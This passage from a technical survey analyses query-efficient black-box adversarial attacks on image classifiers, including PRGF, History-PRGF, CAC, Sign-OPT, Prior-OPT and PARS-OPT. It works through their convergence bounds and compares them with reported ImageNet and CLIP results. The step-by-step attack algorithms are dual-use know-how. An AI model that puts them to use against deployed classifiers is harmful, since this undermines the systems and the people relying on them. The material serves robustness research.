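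A prior also complicates the proof. With RGF, the expected value of the squared cosine C is the same at every step, but with a prior it can depend on the path so far. The length of the gradient can too, so the average of their product may not equal the product of their averages. The general theorem for convex functions avoids this problem by taking the expected value of C given the path so far and averaging its reciprocal.

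Averaging reciprocals gives poor steps a large weight. Suppose an attack on Inception-v3 with 50 random directions has a prior with a cosine of 0.05 on half its steps and a useless prior on the rest. The bound then improves on RGF's by a factor of only 1.9. This factor is low partly because of the method of proof. For a fixed sequence of C values, the simpler argument for random search gives an ordinary average and a factor of 7.7.

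### The predicted saving and the measured one

If the surrogate's gradient kept a cosine of 0.05 throughout an attack on Inception-v3, D would be 0.0025. With 50 random directions, the expected C would be 0.00269, compared with 0.000186 for RGF, so the guaranteed progress per step would be about 14 times larger. In the 2019 experiments, P-RGF cut the mean number of queries by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.5, depending on the classifier.

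The difference between PRGF and P-RGF explains almost none of this gap. The weighted average uses the measurements in nearly the same way as PRGF, and its mean query counts were only 1% to 6% lower than P-RGF's.

Step length probably explains more. In the theory, each step is proportional to the measured slope, so progress grows with the squared cosine. But the attack takes steps of fixed length, so progress grows with the cosine if the loss is nearly linear. In the example, the cosine rises from 0.0137 to 0.0518, so progress per step would rise by a factor of 3.8 instead of 14.

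P-RGF's shortcut works in the opposite direction and makes the result harder to explain. At a cosine of 0.05, P-RGF would use the surrogate alone and make about three queries per step instead of 51, or 17 times fewer. It would also need about 3.7 times fewer steps than RGF, so it would use 62 times fewer queries overall. A constant cosine of 0.05 is therefore hard to reconcile with the measured counts.

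The median attack on Inception-v3 supports this. P-RGF relies on the surrogate alone when it estimates the cosine to be above 0.0192. A step of length 2 then moves at least 0.038 along the true gradient. If the label changes after a distance of about 0.37, the mean for a white-box attack in the ZOO experiments, ten such steps would be enough, or about 30 queries. The median attack took 320. This is a rough inference from different sets of images, but it suggests that most of the queries went to steps where the surrogate was weak.

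An average over images can then hide large savings on some images. If the surrogate cut queries 62-fold on some images and did not help on the others, an overall reduction of 1.8 to 2.5 times would mean that the unhelped images accounted for 39% to 55% of RGF's queries. Real surrogates don't split images into two such distinct groups, but the calculation shows why the hard images determine the mean.

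A more basic problem is that the prediction is a ratio of two upper bounds, which matches the ratio of actual query counts only if both bounds are loose by the same factor. The RGF bound is known to be very loose, since whole attacks took far fewer queries than it gives for matching the progress of one true gradient step.

Cheng and colleagues chose three functions of 256 variables to test the theory and used a biased version of the true gradient as the prior. The prior substantially reduced the number of steps on all three, including the non-convex Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long curved valley. The lemma predicts the direction of the effect, but an attacker would have to measure D during attacks to predict its size.

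### Reusing the previous direction

Smoothness does imply a lower limit on D for one kind of prior, the direction of the previous step. History-PRGF uses this direction as p, so the attacker needs no surrogate.

The limit depends on the step size. Write the step size as s/L, so that s = 1 is the best value for the random-search bound and smaller values of s mean shorter steps. Suppose the last step went along v, where the slope was m. The step had length sm/L, and by smoothness the gradient changed by at most L times that length, or sm. The slope along v is therefore still at least (1 − s)m. A short geometric argument shows that the cosine shrinks by no more than the same factor, even if the gradient's length has changed. Hence

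D ≥ (1 − s)² · (C at the previous step)

With s = 1, the limit is zero because a full step may reach the lowest point along v, where the slope along v is zero and the old direction is useless. After a short step, f is still falling along v, so the old direction remains informative.

Combining this with the lemma gives a recursion for the expected C. If b stands for q/(d − 1), each step keeps at least (1 − b)(1 − s)² of the previous C and adds b. C therefore rises to at least

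b / (1 − (1 − b)(1 − s)²)

With d = 500, q = 10 and a step size ten times too small (s = 0.1), the expected C settles at 0.097 or more, compared with 0.020 for RGF. It gets 90% of the way there in ten steps.

The higher C does not make the search faster than well-tuned RGF, because short steps also make less progress. A step of size s/L guarantees only s(2 − s) times the progress of the best step size at the same C. With s = 0.1, that factor is 0.19, and 0.19 × 0.097 is 0.018, close to the 0.020 of RGF with the best step size. The table gives the same calculation for other step sizes, with progress relative to RGF at s = 1.

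| Step size s | C, RGF | C, with history (at least) | Progress, RGF | Progress, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.097 | 19% | 92% |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.34 | 4% | 67% |
| 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.67 | 1% | 34% |

Past gradients therefore make up for a step size that is too small, but they don't remove the factor d. In this calculation, the guaranteed progress with history is at most q/(d − 1) times that of a true gradient step, for any value of s.

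This also affects the earlier estimate for NES. Successive gradients had a cosine of about 0.9, which suggested that perfect reuse could raise C about 5.3 times. A step size of s = 0.1 produces the same factor of 0.81 in the squared cosine, but a step that short makes only 0.19 times the progress, and 5.3 × 0.19 is about 1. When successive gradients are similar because the steps are short, the gain in C only offsets the slower progress.

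Cheng and colleagues turn the recursion into a full convergence theorem for s between q/(d − 1) and 1:

expected gap ≤ (32/q + 2) · 2LR² · (d/q) / (T − d/q + 1)

with d/q in the denominator rounded up to a whole number. Apart from the first factor and the delay of d/q steps, this is the bound for RGF with the best step size. The first factor is 5.2 for q = 10. A similar theorem covers strongly convex functions, with a guaranteed rate of decrease a tenth of RGF's best. The researchers consider these constants loose. In their tests on two convex functions of 500 variables, History-PRGF with a step size 50 times too small did about as well as RGF with the best step size, or better.

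Reusing past directions can even work better than choosing the best fixed step size when curvature varies, because a step size of 1/L is too small in flatter regions. On a test function that curves steeply only near its minimum, the historical prior sped up the search in the flat outer region.

Each step measures q + 1 slopes, so with q = 1 half of them go to the prior. A larger q reduces that share but narrows the range of step sizes that the theorem covers. Cheng and colleagues used values of q between 10 and 20 in their experiments.

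### The test on MNIST

Cheng and colleagues also tested the historical prior in the MNIST attacks described for random search. They compared RGF and accelerated random search (ARS) with History-PRGF and History-PARS, which adds the prior to ARS, again using 20 random directions per step. The table gives the median number of queries, followed by the number of steps. We get the step count by dividing the median by 21 queries per step without history or 22 with it, and every median divides exactly.

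| Step size | RGF | History-PRGF | ARS | History-PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 777 (37) | 484 (22) | 735 (35) | 484 (22) |
| 0.1 | 1,596 (76) | 572 (26) | 1,386 (66) | 550 (25) |
| 0.05 | not reported | 704 (32) | not reported | 726 (33) |

As the theory predicts, History-PRGF depended much less on the step size than RGF did. Halving the step size from 0.2 to 0.1 doubled RGF's median but raised History-PRGF's by only 18%. Halving it again added another 23%. The researchers attribute this remaining increase to the loss not being smooth.

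Using past gradients saved 38% of queries at a step size of 0.2 and 64% at 0.1, but these results don't establish that it beats a well-tuned RGF. According to the smoothness bound, halving a step size near the best one should raise the number of steps by only about a third. Going from 0.2 to 0.1 doubled RGF's steps, so 0.2 was probably still too small for RGF, and a larger step size might have closed part of the gap.

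The theorem would not cover these attacks even if the loss were convex. Its bound applies only after d/q steps, which is 40 steps on MNIST, where the median History-PRGF attack finished after 22 to 32. For Inception-v3 with 50 random directions, the bound would apply only after 5,365 steps, or about 279,000 queries. The recursion for C applies from the first step and is the more useful guide, although an attacker would need to know L to calculate anything from it.

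### Why acceleration added little

Adding a prior to accelerated search takes more than substituting PRGF's gradient estimate. The method's accumulating sequence needs an estimate that equals the gradient on average. PRGF's estimate does not, because it contains the gradient's full component along the prior but only a small part of the rest.

PARS, the accelerated method of Cheng and colleagues, uses the same slopes in two ways. For the ordinary steps it uses the PRGF estimate. For the accumulating sequence it multiplies the random part, and only that part, by (d − 1)/q, which makes the estimate correct on average. The size of the accumulating steps then depends on

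θ = [ D + b(1 − D) ] / ( L · [ D + (1 − D)/b ] )

where b is again q/(d − 1). A larger θ means faster convergence. The smallest value, at D = 0, is at least as large as for ARS, so the prior can't worsen the guarantee.

The number of steps is proportional to 1/√θ, so a prior helps less here than in plain search. For Inception-v3 with 50 directions and a cosine of 0.05, a prior makes θ about 14 times larger but reduces the number of steps only by a factor of 3.8. If D stays constant as d grows, the PARS bound still grows in proportion to √d, while the plain PRGF bound does not grow. Acceleration makes up for this only when the target accuracy is high enough.

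θ depends on D, which depends on the gradient's unknown length, so PARS estimates that length from the slopes it has already measured. The dependency is also circular, because the point at which the attacker measures D depends on θ. The practical version of PARS starts from a guess and corrects it, which takes two extra slope measurements per step. History-PARS instead reuses θ from the previous step. Neither shortcut has a complete proof.

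A more cautious version does have a convergence proof. It deliberately underestimates D and draws fresh random directions for the step. With 2,000 dimensions and 50 directions, the chance that it overestimates D at a given step is at most 0.00075. Underestimating D reduces θ by no more than half, but the fresh directions require extra queries.

On the ill-conditioned test functions, accelerated methods needed fewer steps than plain ones, and PARS did better than simply substituting the PRGF estimate into ARS. On MNIST, History-PRGF and History-PARS had the same median at a step size of 0.2, and their medians differed by less than 4% at the other two step sizes. As with plain and accelerated random search, the attacks probably end too soon for acceleration to make much difference.

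Acceleration had little room to help. Without help from the prior, and with the method's free constant set to L, the accelerated bound shrinks as 1/(1 + Tq/2d)². After the 22 steps of a median attack, the squared factor is only about 1.6, so the quadratic growth that makes acceleration worthwhile has barely begun.

### How far the assumptions reach

The proofs assume that the attacker can measure slopes exactly, but a finite difference over a distance μ has an error of up to Lμ/2. This error should matter less along a good prior than along random directions, because the slope along the prior is larger. In Inception-v3's input space, the slope along a prior whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.05 is about 26 times the slope along a typical random direction.

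Convexity is the larger restriction. RGF's weaker guarantee for non-convex functions also holds for PRGF, because expected C is at least q/d whatever happened earlier. Cheng and colleagues could not prove how much a changing prior improves that guarantee, because C and the gradient's length may depend on each other. Like the random-search bound, the theorems leave out the perturbation budget.

### A guarantee that the attack succeeds

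Even a convergence theorem that covered neural networks would not guarantee a wrong label. The lowest loss within the perturbation budget could still belong to a correctly classified image. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, aim for a guarantee of success. Their method, CAC, trains a surrogate to imitate the target near one image and attacks the surrogate instead of estimating the target's gradient:

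1. Query the target on the original image x and on the 299 nearest images from a random sample of 10,000.
2. Train a surrogate until it gives the target's label on every queried image, with a margin. In the experiments, the surrogate is a ResNet-18, a small image classifier.
3. Run a white-box attack on the surrogate within an ℓ∞ distance δ of x. Call the result z.
4. Query the target on z. If the target gives the same wrong label as the surrogate, stop.
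5. Otherwise, add z and the target's label to the training set. Restrict the next search to points near z, with a radius equal to a fraction t of the distance between the last two results. Return to step 2.

The proof relies on the shrinking search region, which keeps consecutive results at most t^(j−1) · δ apart after j rounds. Each new surrogate matches the target's label on the previous result, with half the gap between its top two scores above some ε. If γ is the fastest rate at which any surrogate's scores can change, the surrogate must give the previous and new results the same label once they are less than ε/γ apart. The attack on the surrogate succeeded, so the surrogate gives the new result a wrong label and must give the previous result that wrong label too. Since the surrogate matches the target on the previous result, that result had already fooled the target.

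The number of rounds needed is therefore about

ln(δγ/ε) / ln(1/t)

The dimension does not appear directly in the bound, though γ may grow with it. Chistyakova and Pautov set δ = 0.125 and t = 0.99 but report neither γ nor ε, so the bound for their experiments can only be estimated roughly. If changing each value by at most 0.01 is enough to alter the surrogate's label on the original image, γ must be more than ε/0.01 and the bound is at least 251 rounds. The ImageNet experiments allowed 500 queries per image, and the initial training set used 300 of them. The remaining 200 are too few for 251 rounds even at one query per round, and the experiments tested ten candidates in each round to save time.

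A smaller t would reduce the bound, and with t = 0.5 the same estimate gives four rounds. But the proof assumes that the white-box attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round, which is harder when the search region shrinks faster. If the target has no adversarial example within δ of x, this assumption must eventually fail, because the surrogate would have to label every result correctly with a margin and the search region would become too small to contain a point with a different label. The guarantee therefore holds only for images that have an adversarial example within δ. An attacker can check the assumption during each round but cannot know before the attack that it will hold. Chistyakova and Pautov list relaxing the assumption as future work.

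In experiments with access only to the target's labels, CAC succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images against ResNet-50, using a mean of 488 queries. The four hard-label attacks it was compared with also succeeded on every image, though they offer no guarantee. CAC's advantage was its smaller perturbations, with a mean ℓ∞ size of 0.153 compared with 0.180 for the next best attack. But that mean is larger than the stated search radius of 0.125, so at least some of CAC's successes lie outside the region the guarantee covers. On CIFAR-10, CAC used a mean of 291 queries against ResNet-50, fewer than the 300 that the described initial training set requires, so the settings there must have been different.

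## Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT: attacks that see only the predicted label

A hard-label attacker has no loss values to compare, so PRGF and the other score-based attacks don't work without modification. The attacker can still estimate gradients, but only at the decision boundary, the surface where the model's top class changes.

### Measuring distance with labels

Suppose the model labels the original image correctly but mislabels an image 50 units away. The attacker can find a boundary between them by binary search, repeatedly querying the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends have different outcomes. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, stopped their ImageNet searches at a tolerance of 0.0001. Reaching that tolerance from 50 units takes 19 queries, whereas a score-based attacker gets a loss value from a single query.

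HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, moves along the boundary. It starts from an image the model misclassifies and uses the labels of nearby images to estimate the gradient at the boundary. It steps in that direction, then runs a binary search towards the original image to find the next boundary point.

Ray-search attacks look for a direction instead. For a direction θ, let f(θ) be the distance from the original image x to the nearest wrongly labelled point along that ray:

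f(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the model mislabels x + λθ/‖θ‖

The attacker minimises f. Gradient methods apply because f usually changes gradually with θ, even though the predicted label switches abruptly from right to wrong. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, f equals r divided by the cosine of the angle between θ and the direction of the shortest path to the boundary.

OPT, the first attack of this kind, estimated the gradient of f by finite differences along random directions. Each direction needs a new value of f and therefore a new binary search. At 19 queries per search, estimating the gradient for a single step from 200 directions takes 3,800 queries.

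### One query per direction

Sign-OPT reduces the 19 queries to one by asking only whether f rises or falls. The attacker already knows f(θ), so they turn the ray slightly towards a random direction u and query the point at the old distance:

x + f(θ) · (θ + σu)/‖θ + σu‖

If the label there is correct, the boundary is further away along the new ray, so f has risen. If the label is wrong, f has fallen. The attacker multiplies each random direction by +1 if f rose or −1 if it fell, then adds up the results.

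The signs don't show how steep each slope is, and Ma and colleagues calculated how much accuracy this loses. Suppose the q directions are perpendicular, have length 1, and have cosines β₁ to β_q with the gradient of f. After the sign changes they all point uphill, so the cosine of their sum with the gradient is (|β₁| + … + |β_q|)/√q. Squaring this gives q terms of the form βᵢ²/q, where βᵢ² averages 1/d, and q(q − 1) terms of the form |βᵢ||βⱼ|/q, where the product averages 2/(πd). Together they give

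expected C = (1/d) · ( (2/π)(q − 1) + 1 )

Exact slopes would give q/d. For large q, the fraction of this that labels achieve approaches 2/π, or about 64%, so 200 labels are about as useful as 128 exact slopes. This is about 12 times as efficient per query as measuring every slope by binary search.

By this measure, a label-only attacker needs only 57% more queries per gradient estimate than a score-based attacker, but the gap between measured attacks is much larger. In the flat-boundary model, the squared cosines of successive steps add up if each step has the best possible length, so fifty steps with 200 labels each would bring the cosine to about 0.15. With the mean white-box distance of 0.37 from the ZOO experiments on Inception-v3, the perturbation would then have a length of about 2.4. Ma and colleagues measured a mean length of 8.13 for Sign-OPT after the same 10,000 queries. Binary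 searches and step-length searches also use queries, but they would have to use more than nine-tenths of the total to explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a ray search starts far from the original image, where a flat boundary is a poor approximation.

### Taking a usable gradient from a surrogate

Ma and colleagues' Prior-OPT attack adds surrogate gradients to Sign-OPT. Because the attacker is now minimising the distance f, the ideal prior is the gradient of f̂, the same distance measured on the surrogate, rather than an ordinary loss gradient at the original image. But f̂ comes from a binary search, which the attacker can't differentiate directly.

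The solution uses the surrogate's margin. Let h(θ, λ) be this margin at distance λ along θ. The attacker first finds the surrogate's boundary distance λ₀ by binary search, which takes no queries to the target. At that point h is zero. If θ changes slightly, f̂ must change just enough to keep h at zero, so

∇f̂(θ) = −∇_θ h(θ, λ₀) / (∂h/∂λ)

The margin falls as the ray crosses the boundary, so ∂h/∂λ is normally negative there and ∇_θ h points in the same direction as ∇f̂. The attacker can therefore hold λ₀ fixed and differentiate the margin with respect to θ in the usual way. The proof requires a smooth surrogate that classifies the original image correctly and a nonzero ∂h/∂λ at the crossing.

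Targeted attacks complicate this step, because a ray that reaches the target class on the target model may never reach it on the surrogate. In that case, Prior-OPT substitutes whichever wrong class the surrogate predicts one unit beyond the target model's boundary distance. If the surrogate still predicts the correct label there, the attack uses the first wrong class along the ray within 200 units. The prior can therefore describe the boundary of a class other than the attacker's target.

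### Exact slopes for priors, signs for the rest

With s surrogates and q directions in total, one step of Prior-OPT works as follows:

1. Compute a prior from each surrogate and make the priors perpendicular to one another. Draw q − s random directions at right angles to the priors and to one another.
2. Find the sign of the slope along each random direction with one query. Add the signed directions and scale the sum to length 1. Call it v.
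3. Measure the slope of f along each prior and along v, using binary searches.
4. Multiply each of these s + 1 directions by its slope and add the results.
5. Search for the best step length and move θ against this estimate.

Random directions tend to have similarly small cosines with the gradient, so giving them equal weight loses relatively little. But a surrogate's cosine might be 0.2 or 0.002, and using only the sign would weight both equally. Measuring the slope along v as well puts the random part on the same scale as the priors. The result approximates the projection that PRGF computes from scores.

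Let D be the total squared cosine of the perpendicular priors. The expected squared cosine of the Prior-OPT estimate is then

expected C = D + (1 − D) · ( (2/π)(q − s − 1) + 1 ) / (d − s)

Ma and colleagues also tested Prior-Sign-OPT, which uses only signs for the priors as well as for the random directions. The table uses their formulas for Inception-v3, with 200 directions, one of them a prior, to show how many exact random slopes would give the same expected C.

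| Surrogate's cosine | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 128 | 135 | 154 |
| 0.05 | 128 | 171 | 797 |
| 0.2 | 128 | 336 | 10,850 |

Prior-Sign-OPT can do worse than Sign-OPT when the prior is very good. On images with 3,072 values, Ma and colleagues calculate that this happens once the cosine exceeds about 0.61, because the 199 random directions then add more noise than information.

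By the published formula, Prior-OPT beats Sign-OPT when D is above about 2s/(πd), which for one surrogate and Inception-v3 means a cosine above 0.0015. That comparison leaves out the binary searches. If each takes 19 queries, a step with one prior needs about 38 extra queries, which Sign-OPT could use for 38 more random directions. For the prior to be worth using, the cosine then has to exceed about 0.0095, which is still low but six times the published threshold.

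### PARS-OPT looks ahead before measuring

Prior-OPT improves the gradient estimate and then takes an ordinary step. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) adds the accelerated random search described earlier. The attack is called ARS-OPT without surrogates and PARS-OPT with them.

The attack keeps the current direction θ and a second vector m, which accumulates past gradient estimates. Each step first forms a look-ahead direction between them:

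z = (1 − a)θ + am

The attack estimates the gradient at z instead of at θ and uses it for two updates:

θ_next = z − g₁/L

m_next = m − (ζ/a) · g₂

Here L is an upper estimate of the smoothness constant, ζ depends on the quality of the gradient estimate, and the attack recalculates the weight a at every step. The estimate g₁ combines exact slopes along the priors and along v, as in Prior-OPT. The estimate g₂, which is used for the accumulating vector, magnifies the random part, as in PARS. With one prior and 200 directions on Inception-v3, it would magnify that part by a factor of about 2,100.

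Xu and colleagues prove that, for smooth convex functions, an idealised version of PARS-OPT shrinks the expected gap between f and its minimum in proportion to 1/T² after T steps. They prove a slower rate of (ln T)/T for a variant of Sign-OPT. The practical version of PARS-OPT needs extra queries to estimate the quality of the priors and the gradient's length.

### Untargeted attacks on ImageNet

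Both papers fix the number of queries and report how small a perturbation each attack has found by then. An attack succeeds if its ℓ2 perturbation is below √(0.001d), which is about 16.4 for Inception models and 12.3 for classifiers with 224 × 224 inputs. The mean perturbation covers all 1,000 images, including those where the attack failed.

Xu and colleagues attacked the Swin Transformer and Inception-v4, a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image. Swin is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. For Inception-v4, the first surrogate was Inception-ResNet-v2 and the second was Xception, another convolutional network. For Swin, the first was ResNet-50 and the second was ConViT, a transformer with some convolution-like behaviour. The table gives the mean ℓ2 perturbation after 2,000 and 10,000 queries.

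| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, 2,000 | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| SQBA | one | 19.03 | 7.42 | 20.40 | 7.56 |
| Prior-OPT | one | 18.13 | 4.03 | 39.45 | 9.62 |
| Prior-OPT | two | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 |
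| PARS-OPT | one | 14.02 | 3.82 | 29.26 | 5.01 |
| PARS-OPT | two | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |
| QEBA | none | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |

After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, using two surrogate models brought the mean distortion below the success threshold, while Sign-OPT's mean was almost three times the threshold. PARS-OPT's advantage over Prior-OPT shrank from 26% at 2,000 queries to 2% at 10,000. On Swin, the advantage was still 34% at 10,000 queries.

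QEBA, a version of HopSkipJump that searches a smaller space, uses no surrogate, but on Inception-v4 it did slightly better than Prior-OPT with one surrogate at both query counts. This suggests that an attacker can get much of the benefit of a surrogate without having one, as with tiles in score-based attacks. On Swin, however, QEBA did worse than both Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT with two surrogates.

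SQBA, which Park, Miller and McLaughlin published in 2024, combines a surrogate's gradient with HopSkipJump's estimate. Its designers chose the surrogate's weight by experiment, whereas Prior-OPT calculates it from the measured slopes. SQBA still does better when queries are scarce. In tests by Ma and colleagues on Inception-v4, its mean distortion after 1,000 queries was 26.1, compared with 49.3 for Prior-OPT with the same surrogate. Prior-OPT overtook it by 2,000 queries there, but took until 4,000 on GC ViT, another vision transformer, with ConViT as the surrogate.

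Prior-OPT starts slowly partly because its starting direction is the best of 100 random ones. When Ma and colleagues instead started it from a white-box attack on the surrogate, its success rate after 1,000 queries rose from 42.0% to 94.6% against ResNet-101, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Against Inception-v4 it rose from 17.8% to 64.7%, though SQBA with the same kind of start had a slightly smaller mean perturbation. After 10,000 queries on Inception-v4, however, Prior-OPT's mean perturbation was larger from the surrogate's starting point (4.55) than from a random one (4.03).

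Prior-OPT also takes longer to run than Sign-OPT. On one graphics processor, Prior-OPT took 342 seconds per image to make 10,000 queries against ResNet-101, while Sign-OPT took 112 seconds.

### When the surrogate has a different architecture

The surrogate's design matters, but averages over well-matched pairs of models don't show how much. Ma and colleagues used a ResNet-50 surrogate against six target models and a ConViT surrogate against the three transformers. The table shows the mean ℓ2 perturbation after 10,000 queries, with the change from Sign-OPT in brackets. The first three targets are convolutional networks, as is ResNet-50.

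| Target | Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 | Prior-OPT with ConViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4.75 | 2.16 (−55%) | not tested |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.11 | 2.69 (−47%) | not tested |
| SENet-154 | 5.11 | 3.39 (−34%) | not tested |
| GC ViT | 7.19 | 6.07 (−16%) | 4.45 (−38%) |
| Swin Transformer | 9.90 | 9.62 (−3%) | 5.56 (−44%) |
| ViT | 4.57 | 5.20 (+14%) | 3.75 (−18%) |

ResNet-50 helped most as a surrogate against the deeper network in its own family, but on ViT, a standard vision transformer, it eventually made the attack worse than using no surrogate. After 2,000 queries on ViT, Prior-OPT was ahead, averaging 22.7 to Sign-OPT's 25.3, but by 5,000 queries Sign-OPT had overtaken it. Surrogate gradients also become less useful as score-based attacks proceed. Once the prior stops helping, Prior-OPT still spends queries on binary searches at every step, and early steps along a misleading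 prior may also leave θ in a poor region.

A mismatched surrogate can still help an attack. On Swin, after 10,000 queries, SQBA with ResNet-50 reached 7.56, better than Prior-OPT's 9.62. PARS-OPT reached 5.01 with the same surrogate, while ARS-OPT reached 7.21 without one. Prior-OPT's small gain is therefore due to both the surrogate and how the attack uses it.

Adding surrogates is a practical way to guard against choosing a bad one. On Swin, Prior-OPT's mean fell from 9.62 with ResNet-50 alone to 4.90 with ConViT added, and to 2.58 with five surrogates. Four of the five were transformers, so the improvement comes from using both better-matched surrogates and more of them.

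The tests on CLIP address the objection that surrogate and target are usually trained on the same photographs. CLIP was trained to match images to text from the internet, while the surrogates were trained on ImageNet. In the tests, CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text prompts for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and choosing the closest match. The table gives success rates after 10,000 queries, using the threshold of 12.3.

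| Surrogates | Without acceleration | With acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| none | 19.4% (Sign-OPT) | 30.7% (ARS-OPT) |
| ResNet-50 | 51.4% (Prior-OPT) | 65.8% (PARS-OPT) |
| ConViT | 58.9% (Prior-OPT) | 69.1% (PARS-OPT) |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 73.4% (Prior-OPT) | 78.8% (PARS-OPT) |

Ma and colleagues reached 89.8% with Prior-OPT and five surrogates, so a surrogate can be useful without the target's training data. But they selected images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, which may make the models look more alike than they are on ordinary images.

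Both groups also attacked models defended by adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Ma and colleagues found that Prior-OPT did best with two adversarially trained surrogates. On ImageNet, the surrogates and targets were all ResNet-50 models, and each target differed from its surrogates mainly in the perturbation budget used during training, which makes the test favourable to priors. Xu and colleagues used one adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate for attacking another adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a vision transformer protected by MIMIR, a defence that trains on partly hidden images. They report that their family of attacks did best on both targets, but that family includes attacks that use no surrogate.

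### Targeted attacks favour a smaller search space

Priors look much less useful in targeted attacks that use many queries. Xu and colleagues also tested versions of their attacks, marked "-S", that draw the random directions from a space of 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions. The table gives the mean ℓ2 perturbation in targeted attacks after 2,000 and 20,000 queries.

| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, 2,000 | Inception-v4, 20,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 20,000 |
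|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | none | 65.20 | 16.28 | 44.91 | 19.95 |
| Prior-OPT | two | 42.63 | 17.98 | 39.62 | 18.33 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 65.53 | 12.69 | 38.85 | 6.96 |
| PARS-OPT | two | 43.91 | 12.32 | 36.53 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT-S | none | 59.15 | 7.38 | 34.77 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT-S | two | 55.28 | 8.33 | 37.06 | 4.80 |

On Inception-v4, the two surrogates gave Prior-OPT a large early lead over Sign-OPT, but Sign-OPT had overtaken it by the 20,000-query mark. Surrogates reduced the accelerated attack's final perturbation by only 3% on Inception-v4 and 1% on Swin. In the smaller search space, they increased it by 13% and 27%, respectively. ARS-OPT-S, which uses no surrogate, had the smallest final perturbation of all the attacks compared on both targets.

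The ViT results from Ma and colleagues show the same problem. After 20,000 queries, targeted Sign-OPT averaged 8.27, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 averaged 11.07, and adding ConViT raised that to 12.65. Ma and colleagues suggest that when a prior's cosine is small, the binary searches use more queries than the prior saves. Prior-Sign-OPT, which avoids those searches along the priors, did better late in targeted attacks. The substitute classes may add to the problem because they can pull the search towards the wrong boundary.

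In a smaller search space, a prior also has to align more closely with the gradient to be useful. If the whole gradient lay within the 9,408 dimensions, the break-even cosine for Prior-OPT's estimator would rise from 0.0095 to about 0.05. In practice some of the gradient lies outside, so the break-even cosine is lower than that. Dong and colleagues found a similar conflict between using tiles and using good surrogates in score-based attacks.

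Surrogates alone are not enough for a targeted attack. Ma and colleagues removed the random directions from a targeted attack on GC ViT, leaving ResNet-50 as the only prior. The attack used exact slopes and reduced the mean perturbation to 53.4 after 2,000 queries, but it was still 53.4 after 20,000 because the surrogate provided no further useful direction. Sign-OPT, which uses only random directions, reached 13.2.

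The results are also weaker under the ℓ∞ norm, even in untargeted attacks. On ViT, Prior-OPT with two surrogates had a smaller mean perturbation than Sign-OPT after 1,000 queries (0.429 against 0.602), but a larger one after 10,000 (0.106 against 0.064). All four means exceed the ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 common in score-based tests.

### The convex rate and the measured order

Comparing ARS-OPT with Sign-OPT is the clearest test of the proof, since neither uses a surrogate or a reduced space. If the 1/T² rate governed these attacks, ARS-OPT should pull ahead as the attack goes on. It does on Swin and in both sets of targeted attacks, but in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 it leads after 2,000 queries and trails from 4,000 onwards. Acceleration may not be the only reason ARS-OPT wins where it does, because the two attacks also use their queries differently: Sign-OPT searches for a good step length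 at each iteration, while ARS-OPT uses a fixed one.

The convexity assumption fails because f depends only on the direction of θ, not on its length. Such a function can be convex only if it has the same value in every direction where it is finite. Suppose the boundary is a straight line one unit away along the first axis, so that f(θ) = ‖θ‖/θ₁. The value is 1 at (1, 0) and 1.67 at (3, 4), so convexity would allow at most 1.33 at their midpoint, (2, 2), but the value there is 1.41. If the search kept θ₁ fixed at 1, f would be √(1 + θ₂²), which is convex, so the theorem might still be a rough guide to small movements around a good direction.

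But the bound would explain little even for a convex function. Its accelerating factor is

( 1 + (√γ₀/2) · Σ √ζₜ )²

where γ₀ is a free constant and the sum runs over the steps. With 200 label queries per step, 10,000 queries allow at most 50 steps. For ARS-OPT on Inception-v4, with γ₀ set to L, the factor is then about 1.02. The guarantee has barely changed from its starting value, while the measured mean perturbation fell from 46.60 to 9.30 between 2,000 and 10,000 queries. Adding a prior with a constant cosine of 0.1 raises the factor only to 1.12.

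The formula for expected C does better, correctly predicting that well-matched surrogates help and that several help more than one. But it can't predict how much they help without each surrogate's cosine at each step, and it doesn't explain why acceleration helps in targeted attacks. Xu and colleagues credit ARS-OPT-S's targeted results to its look-ahead steps, which they say make the search less likely to settle in a local minimum. They may be right, but the convergence theorem can't support this explanation because it assumes convexity, which rules out such minima.

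## Square Attack and Bayesian optimisation: low counts without estimating a gradient

Most of the attacks described so far follow an estimated gradient, but an attacker who sees scores doesn't need one. Square Attack changes a random patch of the image and keeps the change if the loss improves, much like the direct-search methods that came before Nesterov's bound. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the losses already measured and uses it to choose the next image. On ImageNet classifiers, successful attacks of both kinds often take one or two hundred queries.

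### One square at a time

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced the first method in *Square Attack* (2019). With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each of the three colours by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position.
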